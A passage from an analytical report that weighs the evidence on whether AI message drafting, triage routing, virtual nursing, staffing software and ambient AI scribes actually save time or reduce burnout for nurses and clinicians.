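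The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Suppose 100 messages arrive. Staff answer 20 and, if the 19.4% is a share of answered messages, use the draft for about four. This saves them roughly 93 seconds in all. Spending one second on each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* also notes that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. A hospital could avoid much of the waste by drafting replies only to messages likely to need one.

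In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study from Groningen in the Netherlands, clinicians who used the drafts spent less time writing but more time reading. Those who wrote from a blank page took a median of 34 seconds to read the message and start replying, and 88 seconds to write. Those who kept at least a tenth of the draft took 53 and 74 seconds. Total time was 157 seconds without the draft and 153 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

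Longer replies also took more time in Groningen, with a median total of 198 seconds compared with 117 for short ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and that nearly all needed editing. Measured time savings were inconsistent. The problem has continued beyond the first generation of tools. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail can make editing a draft slower than writing a reply.

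This matters more to nurses than the focus on physicians suggests. In most of the practices in a study reported by Medical Economics, messages went first to a shared pool, where a triage nurse or medical assistant read them and either answered or forwarded them. Drafts may also help these staff more than they help clinicians. In a pilot with 323 staff in 13 specialties, *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) found that drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians three. A likely reason is that many of the support staff's replies are routine, whereas a doctor has to make a decision before writing. The support group included schedulers, so 23 seconds is only a rough guide to what a nurse would save. At that rate, a nurse who used drafts for 20 replies a day would save under eight minutes.

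The vendor, Epic, reported a similar saving for nurses at Mayo Clinic on its blog, of about 30 seconds per message, or potentially 1,500 hours a month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo's plan to expand AI tool access in 2024*. Saving 1,500 hours at that rate would take 180,000 messages, about half the drafts the tool was then producing each month and a much higher rate of use than in New York.

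Drafts can also change who answers. At UCHealth in Colorado, nurses liked them more than doctors did and were the most likely to say that drafts reduced the need to forward messages (study reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Why nurses like AI for MyChart messages*). When a nurse answers a message instead of forwarding it, the doctor saves time and the patient waits less. But answering may take the nurse longer, because she has to make sure the clinical content is right. Measuring only the time per reply would miss these effects on doctors, patients and nurses.

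Sorting messages may save more work than drafting replies to them, because a scheduling request that goes straight to the scheduling desk never takes up a nurse's time. 2 Minute Medicine's *Natural language processing NLP model sped up patient message management* summarises a comparison at four outpatient sites. With automatic routing, staff handled each message fewer times, which makes this one of the clearer cases of AI removing work. The median time until someone first dealt with a message was also an hour shorter.

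Duke later built a sorting tool for its triage nurses. It labels each message with a predicted category before a nurse opens it, so nurses can group similar requests and find urgent ones first. The team reports that average turnaround has fallen from about three days to one. This benefits patients, but it doesn't necessarily mean less work for nurses, and Duke only began measuring the time saved in February 2026. Nurses still forward messages themselves because automatic routing isn't yet in place. Sending scheduling requests and forms directly to the right desk would remove that work, but administrative staff would then have to handle any messages the software sent them by mistake.

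Some hospitals let software talk to patients directly. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes an outpatient trial with 2,185 patients. One group mainly spoke to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. These patients were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses (3.91 against 3.39), and fewer had to repeat questions. But the software failed to flag six of 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. Nurses save much less time if they also have to listen for the answers the software misses than if they step in only when called.

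### Virtual nurses

A virtual nurse is a registered nurse who works by video from another place, often for several wards. *Association of virtual nursing implementation with documentation completeness and interruptions* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for emergency patients who need a hospital bed. The bedside nurse sends a request through the EHR and connects the patient on a tablet. The virtual nurse asks the admission questions and fills in the same flowsheets the bedside nurse would have used. Only alert and responsive patients are eligible.

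The study compared 3,409 virtual admissions with 12,374 in-person ones at two hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Some of the researchers work for UNC Health, a hospital group. The median virtual assessment took 30 minutes, against 25 in person, and the difference after adjustment was about three minutes. Nurses completed more of the 15 tasks in virtual assessments (14.8 against 14.1), with fewer gaps of 30 minutes or more between entries. Khairat and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks might explain the extra time, but their model already adjusted for the number of tasks completed, so something else is probably involved, such as the slower pace of a video call.

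The hospital therefore spends slightly more nursing time on each admission, and the bedside nurse spends much less. Her exact saving is uncertain because the study didn't time her. Her 25 minutes would be the upper limit on the saving, since she still has to set up the call and may have done other things between entries. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston reports that 12,441 virtual visits saved its bedside nurses 2,247 hours, or about 11 minutes per visit, according to the Becker's list that also covers sepsis. At Sentara, a hospital group, virtual nurses take about 15 minutes for an admission or discharge (Becker's Hospital Review's *Sentara links virtual nursing to earlier hospital discharges*). These are the hospitals' own figures, but together with the study they suggest that virtual nursing mostly moves work between nurses rather than removing it.

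Moving work to a remote nurse can still be worthwhile. She may be someone who can no longer work on a ward because of an injury, and she can finish an interview without a call bell interrupting her. *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* (Gorbenko, Bailon and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people, seven of them bedside nurses, about a pilot on a 35-bed unit at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Staff on the unit said the pilot had reduced their paperwork and, they felt, their overtime. The researchers did not measure time.

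The same nurses described new tasks. They had to leave the EHR and open a separate page to request a virtual nurse, then look for her updates. The virtual nurse couldn't print on the ward, so a bedside nurse had to sign in, find the discharge papers and print them. One nurse had seen an admission with both a virtual nurse and an interpreter take over an hour instead of about half an hour, so she preferred to do those herself. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Hospitals address shortage with virtual nurses* (2025) describes a hospital where bedside nurses had to finish admissions and discharges when poor internet connections made the video fail.

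A much larger saving is widely quoted from a six-month pilot on a 45-bed unit at BayCare in Florida. Bedside nurses there said that the virtual nurse saved more than two hours of administrative work per shift, according to AONL's *Pilot study underscores benefits of virtual nursing for discharge*. She completed 1,375 tasks, or seven or eight a day. At Sentara's 15 minutes per task, that is just under two hours a day for the whole unit, or about 13 minutes per nurse if nine nurses shared it. For every nurse to save two hours, each task would have had to spare the unit more than two hours of work. The saving is believable only as a total for the unit. Nurses may still have welcomed it, since voluntary turnover among them fell from 17.8% to 12.2%.

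The broadest evidence is a survey by Muir and colleagues of 880 bedside nurses in 418 American hospitals, conducted between December 2023 and March 2024. Of those who answered the question about workload, 43% said virtual nurses reduced it, but only 8% said by a lot. Another 47% saw no change, and 10% said their workload increased. In a commentary on the survey, *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*, Khairat and Clipper (2025) write that more than half reported no change, but that figure includes the nurses whose workload rose.

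The survey records nurses' impressions rather than measuring time, and it combines very different services, so its overall average can't show which one a hospital should buy. About half of the nurses had virtual colleagues who observed patients, and 45% had colleagues who handled admissions and discharges. The nurses' comments suggest that help with admissions and discharges is more useful. One "LOVE[D]" the help with time-consuming admissions, while much of the irritation concerned calls from observers. Even when a virtual nurse helped with admissions, bedside nurses still had to check the patient's skin, sort out the orders and sometimes correct the virtual nurse's list of medicines.

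Nurses' most serious objection was about staffing. One wrote that management was trying to count virtual nurses "in the floor staffing ratio". At MD Anderson's rate of 11 minutes per visit, a virtual nurse would have to complete about 66 visits to make up for one 12-hour bedside shift, or more than two for every patient on a full 30-bed ward. Muir and colleagues recommend investing in bedside staff first. Several of them have spent years researching nurse staffing, and the survey didn't test that recommendation, but the arithmetic supports their warning against substituting virtual nurses for bedside nurses.

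Evidence on patient outcomes is mixed. Sossong and colleagues cite an evaluation that found no significant difference in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay. *Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions*, a study of nine hospitals, found that 3.7% of patients discharged by a virtual nurse returned to the emergency department within 30 days, against 13.3% of matched patients discharged in person. Fewer returns would mean less work for emergency nurses, but a video call seems unlikely to prevent nearly three-quarters of them. If nurses chose more alert and settled patients for the video service, matching on recorded risk might not have corrected for that.

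### Software that sets the staffing

Staffing software estimates how many patients a ward will have and how much care they will need, then recommends a number of nurses. Scheduling software assigns nurses to shifts. Both can spare managers hours of planning and phone calls.

Wells and Park describe technology adding work for Susan, a composite nurse. She works a night she had asked to have off, because nobody on the staff could override the scheduling system. During the shift, a virtual nurse whose name she doesn't know interrupts her with one patient to send her to another. An "AI nurse" meant to simplify discharge can't understand an older man's accent, and he throws a shoe at the screen, leaving Susan with a distressed patient as well as a discharge to complete. Roschelle Fritz, a nursing researcher at the University of California, Davis, told the Associated Press that programs of this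 kind may suit fairly healthy people, but that the very sick take up most of American health care.

The AI Now Institute is openly critical of the industry. Its health care programme, set out in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, focuses on consequences for patient safety, workers' dignity and public spending. Wells and Park, who drew on focus groups with nurses, a workshop and industry sources, don't accept that there is a shortage of nurses, the usual reason hospitals give for buying these tools. The disagreement matters because a tool that spreads existing nurses more thinly may be better than nothing if hospitals can't find more, but may help them keep staffing low if they could hire more and choose not to.

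Goettl raised a narrower concern with Hagland, that developers sometimes build tools without involving nurses and that these tools may then make the work "more burdensome rather than helpful". He is enthusiastic about sepsis models but wants triage nurses to help design any alert that will reach them during an assessment.

Apps that let nurses bid for single shifts move some scheduling work to the nurses. A hospital can fill a gap without phoning nurses, but the nurse has to keep searching for work and may not know where she will be next week. In Proof News' *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, Katie Wells said the greater threat was worse jobs rather than fewer jobs. She makes a related argument in *AI, Gig Work, and the Future of Nursing*, an interview with Rodrigo and Hendrix (2026). Neither source measures the extra time, much of which would be unpaid and missing from hospital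 records.

Software that scores how sick patients are can produce scores that conflict with nurses' judgement, a problem that leads back to charting. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, half of the nurses said their employer used such scores, and 69% of those said the scores clashed with their own assessments, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Where software predicted outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change its scores to reflect their judgement (Advisory Board (2024) reports the same survey). The union campaigns on this issue, so its figures may overstate how common the problem is.

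The software calculates its scores from the record, so it misses anything a nurse has done or noticed but not yet charted. If a tenth of a ward's work is uncharted, the software may estimate about a tenth fewer nursing hours than the ward needs. The busiest nurses chart latest, so the error would be largest on the wards that most need help. AI charting could reduce this error by getting entries into the record sooner, even if it saved nurses no time.

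## Why do staff report relief when measured savings are small?

Studies of AI scribes often find clearer improvements in how clinicians feel than in how long they work. In the UCLA trial, physicians who got the AI scribe DAX spent about as long writing notes as colleagues without one, but they rated their work as less demanding. Nurses report something similar. In the *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026), a survey by the American hiring marketplace Incredible Health, 86% of nurses who use AI were satisfied with it, while half said their last use had saved them little or no time.

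Researchers measure these feelings with short questionnaires. The Mini-Z covers stress, burnout and working conditions and is scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores being better. Physician task load combines four ratings of how demanding the work feels into a score from 0 to 400. The work exhaustion scale in Stanford's Professional Fulfillment Index measures how drained people feel by their job, from 0 to 4.

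### Well-being in the two randomised trials

The table shows how each scribe changed scores relative to the control group in the UCLA trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Task load (lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
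| Mini-Z (higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

With DAX, task load fell by a tenth of the scale although writing time hardly changed. Nabla cut writing time, but its gains in well-being were slightly smaller, and the intervals for two of them just include zero. The trial shows that physicians can feel relief without a measurable saving in writing time. It doesn't show that DAX brings more relief than Nabla, because chance could easily explain the difference. The well-being results were secondary outcomes, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm them.

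In Wisconsin, where practitioners saved about 20 minutes on notes per eight-hour day, the trial's main outcome was well-being. Scores for work exhaustion and interpersonal disengagement (feeling distant from patients and colleagues) fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. That interval barely excludes zero, and the rise fell short of the trial's threshold for a meaningful improvement.

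In UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, chief medical information officer Joel Gordon called the data "indisputable". UW Health ran the trial in its own clinics and helped fund it. The random order of the waves makes the result stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but the practitioners rated their own exhaustion and knew whether they had the scribe.

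### What a new hospital can expect

In a 2026 review of 21 studies of AI and clinicians' workload, Gong and colleagues pooled three results for work exhaustion and three for burnout. Exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.58), and the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 0.25 to 0.86). They rate the certainty of the burnout evidence as low.

Those confidence intervals describe the average effect. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect at a new site would probably fall. For exhaustion, this runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. For burnout, the odds ratio runs from 0.06 to 3.82, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. If half of a hospital's clinicians were burnt out before the scribe arrived, that range would put the share afterwards anywhere between 6% and 79%.

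The pooled studies agreed closely, so the wide range doesn't mean that scribes failed at some sites. Most of the width comes from the review's cautious statistical method, which also widened its interval for documentation time. The review therefore gives a new hospital some reason to hope for less burnout but no basis for promising it.

The exhaustion figure also covers more than scribes, although the review describes it as a scribe result. It combines the UCLA and Wisconsin trials with a study of 162 physicians who got AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. Their exhaustion fell by 0.33 points in five weeks, almost the same as with DAX. Such drafts have saved little or no time in other studies, so these physicians may also have felt relief without saving much time.

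### Testing the explanations

Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham and senior author of the study of five American health systems, said the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. This is her judgement, since the study measured time rather than burnout, but it is reasonable. Saving sixteen minutes might matter a great deal if it shortened a doctor's evening work, but the study found no significant change in work outside scheduled hours.

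A better explanation is that the scribe spares doctors from typing while they listen. Doing both is hard work, and a doctor who stops typing may feel less strain even if the consultation lasts just as long. The Singapore study of nine clinicians fits this well, since eye contact rose with the scribe while total time barely changed.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Of those users, 70% said it had reduced their mental workload during consultations, though most of them chose "somewhat" rather than "significantly". One GP wrote that he could "concentrate on the patient rather than the keyboard". But 80% also believed that the scribe had cut their documentation time, so the survey doesn't show how much of the relief came from being able to focus on one thing and how much from having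 less to write.

Gong and colleagues' review provides only a weak test of this explanation. If divided attention were the main problem, mental demand should show the clearest improvement. In two studies without control groups, ratings of time pressure, effort and mental demand fell by similar amounts, but the fall in mental demand was not statistically significant because its size differed between the studies.

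A draft may also help because the clinician no longer has to remember the details of several patients until she can write them down. Recognising a detail on a screen is easier than recalling it at the end of the day. This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. The earlier finish of AI notes at Inova would fit it, but that result was uncertain. The pooled burnout scores do not separate relief from remembering less and relief from typing less.

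A novelty effect is easier to test, at least roughly. If clinicians were only pleased because the tool was new, the improvement should shrink over the following months. The table lists five before-and-after studies from the review by how long clinicians had used a scribe.

| Site | Clinicians | Time with scribe | Burnt out before | Burnt out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | 265 | 42 days | 50.6% | 29.4% |
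| Sutter Health | 100 | 12 weeks | 42.1% | 35.1% |
| An academic medical centre | 35 | 3 months | 69% | 43% |
| Six health systems | 263 | 3–6 months | 51.9% | 38.8% |
| Akron Children's Hospital | 84 | 6 months | 54.9% | 33.3% |

The fall after six months in Akron was as large as the fall after six weeks at Mass General Brigham, so the relief doesn't seem to wear off quickly. But different clinicians answered different questionnaires at the two sites, and following the same people for a year or more would be a much better test.

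None of the five studies had a control group, and burnout among American physicians was already falling, from 62.8% in 2021 to about 45% in 2023. At that pace, a before-and-after study would show a drop of four or five points over six months even without a scribe. Mass General Brigham's figure also covers only the clinicians who answered both surveys, and people who gave up on the tool may have been less likely to answer the second one.

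Many of the participants were volunteers, and people who volunteer when they are overworked may feel better a few months later anyway. The randomised trials control for this, because the control group would recover too. But they don't control for participants' hopes of getting a scribe. A physician who wanted one and was assigned to the control group may judge the same working day more harshly, which would widen the gap between the groups.

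The size of the DAX result is another reason to suspect that hope played a part. Physicians used the scribe in only a third of their visits. If their task-load score reflects an average over all visits, and the whole improvement came from those where they used the scribe, the load in those visits must have fallen by about 119 points, or 30% of the scale. That is possible, but it's a large drop for a tool that barely changed how long they spent writing. Some of the relief may come from knowing that the scribe is there for a difficult visit, and some from expecting it to help.

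Researchers can't hide from clinicians whether they have a scribe, so they can't control for expectations as a drug trial does with a placebo. Gong and colleagues marked down the Wisconsin trial because participants rated themselves and knew what they were using, but found no measurement problem in the UCLA trial, where the same was true. In an extreme case from their review, eight psychiatrists in a simulation scored their workload at 461 without a scribe and 25 with one. That is a fall of 95%, more than a scribe could actually remove from the work of a psychiatric consultation.

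Two findings suggest that the reported relief is more than politeness towards a new tool. In Wisconsin, exhaustion improved much more than fulfilment, whereas people who were simply being generous would probably have improved both scores. Clinicians also report when AI makes their work harder. Staff in a children's emergency department rated their workload at 43 out of 100 before a sepsis model was introduced and 57 afterwards.

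The most likely explanation is therefore that AI does reduce strain, mainly during the visit, and that hope and the lack of blinding make the reduction look larger than it is. Some of the relief may come from practices that are worse for patients. A clinician who signs drafts without reading them closely will feel less burdened than one who checks every line, and none of the 21 studies in the review directly measured the burden of checking.

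### What nurses report

Only three of the 21 studies included nurses, and none of the three tested a documentation tool. One was the sepsis study, and another found that, in a simulation, software for managing massive blood transfusions lowered workload ratings from 64.5 to 57.1.

The third study tested an app that offers nurses personalised help with burnout but takes no work away from them. Researchers in South Korea randomly assigned 120 nurses to the app, a standard programme or a waiting list. After four weeks, the app group's scores for personal burnout had fallen from 67.5 to 44.7, a significant improvement compared with the other groups. Nurses' burnout scores can therefore improve a great deal while their workload stays the same, so a better score doesn't show that AI charting has reduced the work.

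Staff can also save time without a clear gain in satisfaction. Nurses in the German care homes saved about 15 minutes a shift and believed they had saved 31, but their satisfaction with the workplace did not change significantly.

Most of what nurses have said about AI comes from surveys, and the wording and sponsor of each one matter. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review in October that daily use had reached 32%. The figure appears to come from the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference products. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 152 American nurses for the report in March, and 32% said they used generative AI at work "multiple times per day", up from 16% a year earlier. The margin of error for a sample that size is about seven percentage points either way.

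Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 44% of respondents used AI at least once a day. Much of this use had little to do with charting. The most common purposes were summarising literature or analysing data (43%), writing patient education materials (41%) and checking drug interactions (37%). Only 29% used AI to draft handovers, discharge summaries or nursing notes.

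Adoption estimates from other surveys are far lower or higher, depending on the question asked. In a survey by the website Nurse.org, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 25% of nurses had personally used an AI tool at work in the past 30 days. Elsevier, a publisher that also sells clinical software, found that 41% of the 692 nurses it surveyed worldwide used AI for work, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*.

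Nurses' hopes for AI are higher than their experience of it so far. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 64% of nurses believed that AI can reduce burnout. In McKinsey's survey of more than 500 American nurses, *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, over 80% said AI can help improve patient care at least somewhat, but only about 2% said it was embedded in everything they do. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, seven in ten physicians saw opportunities for AI to automate tasks that contribute to burnout. None of these figures measures relief that staff have already felt.

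One question in the Wolters Kluwer survey does concern experience. Ipsos asked whether generative AI "is making it possible" to spend more time on patient care, and 61% of nurses said yes. The report describes this result more weakly, as a belief that AI "can help" clinicians do so. Even the stronger version is only an impression, with no estimate of minutes saved, and nurses have overestimated their savings before.

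Incredible Health surveyed more nurses (2,240) and asked about time more directly. If the 86% who were satisfied and the 50% who saved little or no time when they last used AI are shares of the same group, at least 36% of users were satisfied despite saving little or no time on that occasion. They may value AI for clearer wording or a quick answer about a drug. But only 8% of the nurses who used AI used a specialised tool for recording conversations, while 65% used general assistants such as ChatGPT or Copilot, so the satisfaction figure is weak evidence about AI charting.

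The company argues that training makes AI save time, because 24% of trained users reported saving more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of untrained users. But hospitals that train their nurses may also buy better tools, and nurses who like AI may be more willing to attend the training. The survey can't separate these effects from the effect of the training itself.

The most critical survey is a 2024 one by the union National Nurses United, answered by more than 2,300 members, in which many nurses disputed the software's patient scores. Sixty per cent disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to make patient safety the first priority when it introduced AI, but that measures trust in employers rather than experience of the tools. The answers about handovers are closer to nurses' experience. About 12% of the nurses said that software generated their handovers, and 48%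 of nurses whose employers used automated handovers said the reports didn't match their own assessment. The union says its findings contradict the claim that new technology frees clinicians from documentation, but its published results include no question about time. The survey also closed five months before even an early adopter like Baptist Health began using AI charting.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses from seven hospitals in Shanghai and Jiangsu for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*. The nurses were willing to use AI for standard, fairly low-risk work such as documentation and teaching, provided that it didn't replace their judgement or their contact with patients. All of them already knew the tools, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and the researchers recruited through their own networks, so the study left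 out nurses who had avoided AI altogether. It explored what nurses intended to do and provides no evidence that AI had made their shifts easier.

### Is relief enough?

A doctor who works the same hours but goes home less drained is better off, and a hospital could reasonably buy an AI scribe for that reason alone. To confirm the effect, it would need to compare users with colleagues still waiting for the tool, and keep measuring long enough to see whether the relief lasts. There is still little evidence of this benefit for ward nurses, because the trials that found relief tested a different tool on staff who keep a different kind of record.

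Relief doesn't replace time with patients, though. If a nurse feels less tired but has the same five patients and the same hours with them, a patient who needs help to reach the toilet waits as long as before. She may be kinder or more attentive when she arrives, but a burnout questionnaire doesn't measure that or the wait. If a manager took better burnout scores as a sign of spare capacity and gave her a sixth patient, each patient's share of her time would fall by a sixth, and her relief would probably disappear too.

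## Where do the saved minutes go?

When an AI tool saves time on records, clinicians can give each patient more attention, see more patients, catch up on other work, take proper breaks or go home on time. Employers can also run the service with fewer staff. Each saved minute can go to only one of these uses, but hospitals tend to promise several at once. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, announced that an AI scribe had freed clinicians to spend "nearly a quarter more time with patients", and that emergency clinicians using it had seen 13.4% more patients per shift (GOSH (2025)). The two results came from different sites, so both could be true.

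### More attention for the same patient

The London trial tested TORTUS, a scribe made by a British start-up of the same name, at nine NHS sites between May 2024 and April 2025. GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital, published the full account in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The often-quoted total of about 17,000 encounters includes every recorded use of the scribe, but the result for time with patients comes from 2,095 consultations at five of the sites, where observers timed 104 clinicians before and after they got the scribe.

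Observers counted a minute as direct care only if the clinician was talking to, listening to or examining the patient and doing nothing else. The median share of the consultation spent this way rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, a relative increase of about 23.5%. Consultations also got shorter, from a median of 18.4 minutes to 16.9, so minutes of direct care rose by a smaller percentage. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 12.9 minutes of direct care before and 14.6 after, an increase of about 1.7 minutes, or 14%.

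The definition makes some gain almost certain, because when a doctor stops typing while the patient talks, those minutes become direct care even if the conversation is exactly the same. The change can still matter to patients, one of whom said it was "nice for the doctor to give their full attention to me". But satisfaction was already high, and surveys found no significant difference in overall satisfaction with and without the scribe. GOSH's announcement nevertheless says that patients and carers reported greater satisfaction.

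The shorter appointments are also weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis excluded work the clinician did after the patient left, when much of the checking happens. In an earlier pilot with 11 clinicians at GOSH, the share of time spent on direct care rose from 71% to 80% while consultations stayed at about 20 minutes.

The London trial had no control group, and the clinicians volunteered. The observers worked for GOSH and knew which consultations used the scribe, which could have influenced their judgement of whether a doctor was giving a patient her full attention. GOSH had partnered with TORTUS in 2023, and the company supplied the product free for the trial. In October 2025, the hospital rolled it out across its outpatient services, according to HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025). NHS England sponsored the study, and the hospital's chief clinical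 information officer, who was on the project team, is also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI. This doesn't make the result wrong, but everyone involved had reasons to hope for a good one.

In the Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Bin Mohammad Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers also timed the work after the patient left, and total time per patient barely changed. They recorded more eye contact with the scribe, which works out at about 24 extra seconds per patient. The nine clinicians were experienced users who chose which of their clinics the observers would attend, so these results are probably close to the best the tool could achieve there. Of 39 patients surveyed after a consultation with the scribe, 27 said the doctor had focused on them more, but nobody surveyed patients seen without it.

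How much attention a scribe can return to patients depends on how much the clinician used to type in front of them. In the Dutch general practice study by van Linschoten and colleagues, documentation time fell by 42.7 seconds per consultation, but almost all the GPs said they had barely typed during consultations before. Most patients noticed no difference, and their scores on a questionnaire about the visit did not change. Consultations were 61 seconds shorter on average, but the confidence interval ran from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer, so there may have been no change.

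### More patients

In Rotenstein and colleagues' study of five American health systems, clinicians with an AI scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81). The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, according to Mass General Brigham.

Half a visit a week uses only part of the time saved. Total EHR time fell by 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours, so a clinician with 20 hours of booked patients a week would save about 34 minutes. Half of a 30-minute visit would use 15 of them. EHR work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, so the other 19 minutes did not measurably shorten clinicians' evenings. They may have gone to longer conversations, phone calls or breaks, none of which an EHR log records.

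One likely reason visits rose only slightly is that clinics book patients into fixed slots. If a doctor finishes a 20-minute appointment in 18 minutes, the next patient still arrives at the booked time. Using the saved minutes for more visits means rebuilding the schedule, and the manager who does that decides how the time is used.

Some hospitals report much larger increases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge*, Samaritan Health Services in Oregon says clinicians using Abridge's scribe saw 18% more patients, although it had not changed its policy on encouraging extra visits. For a doctor with 50 visits a week, that would be nine more. Samaritan is an Abridge customer reporting its own results, and a rise that large probably has other causes too, such as new clinicians building up their patient lists.

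The London trial looked at patient numbers in three settings outside ordinary clinics.

| Setting | Clinicians with the scribe | Time | Patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 24 | First note: 12 minutes before, 6 after | 9.10 per shift before, 10.36 after |
| Ambulance service, by phone | 11 | Per call: 17 minutes for colleagues, 15 for users | 2.0 per hour for colleagues, 2.3 for users |
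| Ambulance crews | 7 | Per call: 58.4 minutes before, 55.6 after | 0.7% fewer per shift |

The emergency department was at St George's Hospital in south London. On an eight-hour shift, 9.10 patients is one every 53 minutes and 10.36 is one every 46. The difference is about the same as the time saved on the first note, so clinicians would have had to spend nearly all the saved time on extra patients, leaving almost none for breaks or conversation. That is possible in a department with a full waiting room. The time between a clinician taking on a patient and the patient being ready to leave or be admitted also fell by 7.45%, which suggests that something did speed up.

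The evidence that the scribe caused the increase is weaker. The trial used the three months before the scribe arrived as its baseline and did not compare the 24 users with the rest of the department's 90 staff. How many patients a doctor sees also depends on how many turn up, how ill they are and who else is on duty. If the users saw more patients from the same queue, their colleagues may have seen fewer. TORTUS's *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen* lists the single site and the lack of randomisation as caveats, and says the company collaborated on the work.

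York Health Economics Consortium, which GOSH commissioned, used these results to estimate that scribes for all 11,055 emergency doctors in England would create £658 million of extra capacity a year and save £176 million in documentation time. The consortium assumed that doctors can use 80% of the saved time to see more patients. TORTUS adds the two sums to get £834 million, which counts most of the minutes twice, first as time not spent on notes and again as the patients seen in that time.

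The estimate of 9,259 extra emergency patients a day is also too high. It assumes that all those doctors work every day, but the same model has each of them working 220 days a year, which would lower the figure to about 5,600. Even that is only how many more patients the doctors would have time to see. Emergency departments don't control how many patients arrive, so the likely benefit is shorter waits, which may be what patients want.

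The ambulance results show how crews can save time without treating more patients. They spent three minutes less at the scene but one minute more at the hospital after handing the patient over. The net saving was 2.8 minutes per call, so a crew would need to save time on about 20 calls to make room for one more. The number of calls a crew attends in a shift also depends on travel and on when the next emergency comes in.

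On its own page about the ambulance trial, TORTUS reports 25% more patients per shift for clinicians who drive to emergencies alone. This is the rise in the median, from four patients to five. The mean rose 6%, from 4.25 to 4.5, and the result comes from five people. GOSH DRIVE warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions, and the same caution applies to the crews who saw no more patients. The phone result comes from comparing volunteers with colleagues, so it may partly reflect who volunteered. GOSH DRIVE gives no separate results for nurses in any setting.

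### Other work, and going home

Interviews suggest that much of the saved time goes to work that was already waiting. In the Dutch study, one GP used it to deal with more complaints in the same consultation, while others did practice administration. Most said they were running less behind. A few got no benefit because they used to type while patients undressed for an examination and now just waited.

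The London interviews with 55 clinicians found a similar mixture. One clinician answered emails between patients. Another used to write up notes at the end of the clinic or the day, and said the scribe had "massively shortened my day". A third, in the emergency department, didn't think the scribe had saved them any time, but said the hospital was "getting more doctor time out of me". The interviews show that saved time went to all these uses, but not how many minutes went to each.

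The clearest evidence of less evening work comes from Massachusetts General Hospital, where primary care clinicians used an AI scribe to draft notes and a remote human scribe put the finished notes into the EHR. After 50 days, time in the EHR outside standard hours had fallen by 41% among 181 clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham’s hybrid ambient approach pays off*. The programme also improved financial productivity (I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025)). The study was retrospective, so other changes may have contributed. If the programme did reduce evening work, part of the reason is that the hospital paid human scribes to do some of it.

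Some of the saved minutes may have been useful thinking time. Two doctors, Hassey and Gooch (2026), accept the London figures in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, but argue that writing the note is one of the moments when a GP thinks about the case. One Dutch GP also described summarising as part of clinical reasoning, and a clinician in the London trial said that typing helped them process what a patient had said. However, several Dutch GPs said the scribe helped them think in a more structured way, and used its summary to check the details with the patient. Neither trial measured whether the clinicians' decisions got better or worse, so the worry is reasonable but untested.

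### A nurse's minutes come in small pieces

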